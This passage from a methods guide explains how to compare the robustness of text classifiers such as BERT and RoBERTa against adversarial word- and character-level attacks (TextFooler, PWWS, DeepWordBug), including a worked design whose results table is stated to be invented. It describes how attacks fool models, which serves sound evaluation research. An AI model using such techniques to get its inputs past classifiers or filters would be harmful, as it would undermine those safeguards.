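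| Tested model | Accuracy under its own attack | Accuracy on texts made for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10% | 75–78% |
| BERT | 11% | 71–83% |
| BERT-large | 12% | 86–87% |

The last column alone would make all three models look fairly robust. A fixed set of altered texts also favours victim models that differ from the model it was made for. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found that altered texts transfer better within a family of architectures than between families, and that transfer between two families can be stronger in one direction than the other. Texts made for BERT would therefore put RoBERTa at a disadvantage in a comparison with an LSTM.

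A fixed set tests every victim on the same texts. A fresh attack stops at a different text for each victim, so one victim may fail on "lovely" and another on "nasty", and human readers have to judge each version separately. With a fixed set, readers judge 500 texts once, and the researcher can discard those that no longer express the original emotion before testing any victim. The victims' confidence scores and query counts no longer matter. The set also works for closed models and lets other researchers repeat the test exactly.

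Attacking each model separately better measures how easily a determined attacker can fool it, while a fixed set of altered texts better measures how well it handles changes that weren't designed to fool it. To avoid favouring one of the models being compared, a researcher can build the fixed set with random edits or by attacking several other models. If the set comes from attacks on other models, it should also include the altered texts that failed to fool them, because otherwise it contains only texts that exploit those models' weaknesses.

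### Victims that return only a label

A prompted language model often replies with only a label, such as "joy", without probabilities. This breaks most of the attacks described so far. When TextFooler deletes "feeling", "hopeful" or "tomorrow" from "i am feeling hopeful about tomorrow" and the answer is "joy" each time, all three words get an importance score of zero. TextFooler then tries them in an arbitrary order and can't pick out the most damaging substitute. The resulting low success rate would be weak evidence that the language model is robust.

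The researcher could estimate the probability by querying the model 20 times and counting the answers. At a true probability of 0.9, the estimate would have a margin of about 13 points, too wide to detect a word that lowers the probability of joy by 2 points. The repeated queries would also raise the total per tweet from 150 to 3,000. With the randomness switched off, the model would mostly give the same answer, so the counts would be useless.

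Attacks designed for models that return only a label usually start from a heavily altered text that the model already misclassifies, then restore original words as long as the label stays wrong. *TextHacker* (2022) introduces one such attack and compares it with others against BERT on IMDB. With up to 2,000 queries, the genetic and particle swarm attacks do much worse than those designed for label-only models. They catch up quickly after that but stay behind TextHacker.

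For a fair comparison, the researcher has to run the label-only attack on every victim, hiding any probabilities the victim provides, or else test every victim on a fixed set of edited texts. She also has to send each original text to the language model several times, because an answer that changes without any edit doesn't count as a successful attack. The prompt and the model version are part of the victim, so both have to stay the same throughout.

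### Two proposed standards

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that developers need attacks to evaluate a model, whereas researchers have mostly used models to rank attacks. Their framework tests a model on eight kinds of change to the text. Three affect characters (typing errors, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings), three affect words (synonyms, replacements from a masked language model and changed word endings), and two affect sentences (altered syntax and irrelevant additions). The attacks may use fixed rules, the model's scores or its gradients.

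The framework also reports two results for each text. The worst-case score counts a text only if the model labels every altered version correctly, whereas the average score is the share of versions it labels correctly. When random typing errors changed 5 per cent of the characters in SST-2 sentences, RoBERTa labelled 90.1 per cent of the versions correctly on average, but it labelled every version correctly for only 35.5 per cent of the sentences. When the attack used RoBERTa's scores to place the errors in important words, the average score fell to 71.7 per cent, while the worst-case score rose to 66.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues think the guided attack lowered the worst-case score less because it left most words unchanged.

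They then combine the scores at different levels of change, giving more weight to light changes because these are more likely to preserve the label. If θ₁ is the score for the heaviest changes and θₙ the score for the lightest, the calculation starts with V₁ = θ₁ and continues with

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With β at 0.5, the lightest level gets half the weight, the next a quarter and so on. For the guided typing errors, the worst-case scores fall from 66.3 at 5 per cent of characters to 5.8 at 60 per cent, and the final score is 49.8. The paper's text recommends a smaller β to emphasise heavy changes, but in the formula a smaller β gives more weight to light ones.

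The weighting doesn't fully solve the problem of invalid texts. Three annotators judged 50 successful texts for each kind of change at each level. At the 5 per cent level, they accepted 96 per cent of the texts with typing errors but only 44 per cent of those with synonyms. On emotion tweets, where a single word usually exceeds the 5 per cent level, half of the final score for synonyms would also depend on how the program rounds.

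Chen and colleagues tested only two sizes of RoBERTa and left other architectures to future work. The larger model was more robust to every kind of change, but it also performed better on ordinary text, and they did not separate the two effects.

Wang and Lin instead fix six datasets, four pretrained models, the default TextAttack settings for TextFooler and TextBugger, and a common list of measures, and they attack entire test sets rather than samples. Their aim is to compare defences, so the comparison between architectures is a by-product. Under TextFooler, BERT and RoBERTa differ by 1.2 points on SST-2, which is within sampling error even with all 1,821 test sentences. Under TextBugger, BERT keeps 28.1 per cent and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, keeps 39.7, a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

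None of the benchmark's six datasets concerns emotions, and its results are single figures without intervals, repeated training or human judgements. Its default settings also keep TextFooler's exemption for short texts. Wang and Lin leave out generative language models because Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 had lower clean accuracy than the BERT-type models. Both are small models from 2024, so their results are not a good reason to exclude current generative models.

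### A worked design

The design below has five victims, and each planned comparison changes as little as possible.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Victims | BiLSTM; BERT from random weights; pretrained BERT; DistilBERT; RoBERTa |
| Datasets | Emotion; GoEmotions comments with one label, merged into six broad emotions plus neutral |
| Word-level attacks | TextFooler, PWWS |
| Character-level attacks | DeepWordBug, the typing errors of Pruthi and others |
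| Training seeds | Three per victim and dataset |
| Limits for all attacks | Three changed words, 500 queries |
| Extra limits, word level | Same part of speech; similarity to the original text, with no exemption for short texts |
| Extra limits, character level | One edit per word of four or more letters; first and last letters fixed; no edit that produces another dictionary word |

The BiLSTM uses BERT's tokenizer and starts from random word vectors, so it differs from the random-weights BERT mainly in architecture. The random-weights BERT differs from pretrained BERT only in its starting weights. DistilBERT and RoBERTa each differ from BERT in several ways, so comparing them with BERT can rank the models but can't isolate the cause of a gap. The list of protected words keeps the negations but drops "alone" and "empty", so attacks can change those two words.

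Training each of five victim models on each of two datasets with three seeds takes 30 training runs. Running four attacks on each trained model takes 30 × 4 = 120 attack runs.

**Sample size.** Let *d* be the share of texts on which the attack fools exactly one of two victims, and *g* the gap between their success rates. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap with a paired test, the researcher needs about

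$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

common texts. If *d* is 15 per cent and *g* is 5 points, *n* is about 470. She draws 1,000 test texts from Emotion and 1,500 from GoEmotions, where the victims make more errors. If about 750 and 500 of these turn out to be common to all 15 models, both datasets have enough.

The formula accounts for variation from the choice of texts but not for variation between seeds. Across the attacks and datasets, the four planned comparisons produce 32 tests, of which one or two would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance alone. The researcher should therefore name the comparisons in advance and use a stricter threshold, for instance by applying Holm's correction.

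If each model labels about 900 of the drawn texts correctly on each dataset, there are about 27,000 pairs of a model and a text. Running four attacks on each pair makes about 108,000 attacks.

| Attack | Queries per text | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 150 | 152 for 21-word texts in Li and colleagues; 91 for SST-2 sentences in Wang and Lin |
| PWWS | 130 | 132 for single sentences in Przybyła and colleagues |
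| DeepWordBug | 40 | 20 for the ranking, then four edits on each of five words |
| Typing errors | 350 | About 25 possible errors in each of ten words for the first change, and part of a second round |

The total is 670 queries per pair, or about 18 million overall. The budget of 500 caps it at 54 million. Queries may not be the slowest part, however. Ni and colleagues measured 40 seconds per tweet for TextFooler against DistilBERT, and at that rate TextFooler alone would take more than 12 days on one machine. A trial with 20 texts per attack would show whether the estimates are realistic.

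**Human check.** The researcher draws 200 common texts from each dataset, and three readers choose an emotion for each original. Suppose at least two agree with the dataset's label on 150 texts from Emotion and 100 from GoEmotions. For these 250 texts, she collects every altered version that fooled a victim, using one seed per victim and at most 20 versions per text. Three readers label each version without seeing the original or knowing which victim it fooled. Three new readers also relabel each original, to measure how often readers disagree on unaltered text.

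No reader should see two versions of the same text. Each text has up to 22 versions, and three readers judge each version, so the study needs at least 66 readers. Together they make at most about 17,000 judgements, which takes about 70 hours at 15 seconds each. The 250 texts include those on which attacks failed, so the researcher can calculate the valid success rate directly.

### The results table

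Each combination of dataset and attack gets its own table. The percentages below are invented results for TextFooler on the Emotion dataset. Success rates cover the common texts, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack cover all 1,000 drawn texts, and the valid rate covers the 150 texts with agreed labels.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Success, 50 queries | Success, 150 queries | Success, 500 queries (three seeds) | Accuracy under attack | Valid success |
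|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 91 | 48 | 80 | 92 (91, 92, 93) | 7 | 41 |
| BERT, random weights | 89 | 45 | 77 | 90 (88, 90, 92) | 8 | 40 |
| DistilBERT | 93 | 30 | 64 | 84 (82, 84, 86) | 14 | 38 |
| BERT | 93 | 27 | 60 | 80 (78, 80, 82) | 18 | 36 |
| RoBERTa | 93 | 28 | 59 | 81 (77, 81, 85) | 17 | 39 |

A second table gives the gap for each planned comparison, with its interval. Pretraining lowers the attack success rate against BERT by 10 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5.5 to 14.5 points using three seeds per model. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa is 1 point, with a margin of error of at least 7 points.

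A chart next to the tables shows the success rate at every budget from 0 to 500 queries, with one curve per victim model and a band for the variation across seeds. *BufferSearch* (2023) uses a similar chart to compare attacks on BERT. TextFooler's curves in our chart would stay at zero for about the first 20 queries, because it uses them to rank the words. The table columns for 50 and 150 queries are points on these curves and show that pretraining gives a larger advantage at small budgets.

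The valid success rates for the two versions of BERT differ by only 4 points. If the attack produced a valid success against exactly one of them on 30 of the 150 texts, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the human check would not confirm the difference.

### Wording the conclusion

These results would support this statement: "On the Emotion dataset, TextFooler changed the answer of pretrained BERT on 80 per cent of the common texts, compared with 90 per cent for the same network trained from random weights. The attack was limited to three changed words and 500 queries. Our human check was too small to show whether the difference also holds for texts that kept their emotion." The statement specifies the data, attack and limits, and attributes the difference only to pretraining, which the design isolated.

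These results would not support the claim that BERT is the most robust architecture for emotion classification. The design can't distinguish BERT from RoBERTa, on which the attack's success rate is only one point higher. The BiLSTM and the randomly initialized BERT do differ mainly in architecture, but their rates are only 2 points apart, well within the variation between seeds. "Robust" is also a poor description of BERT, since the attack flips four in five of its correct predictions.
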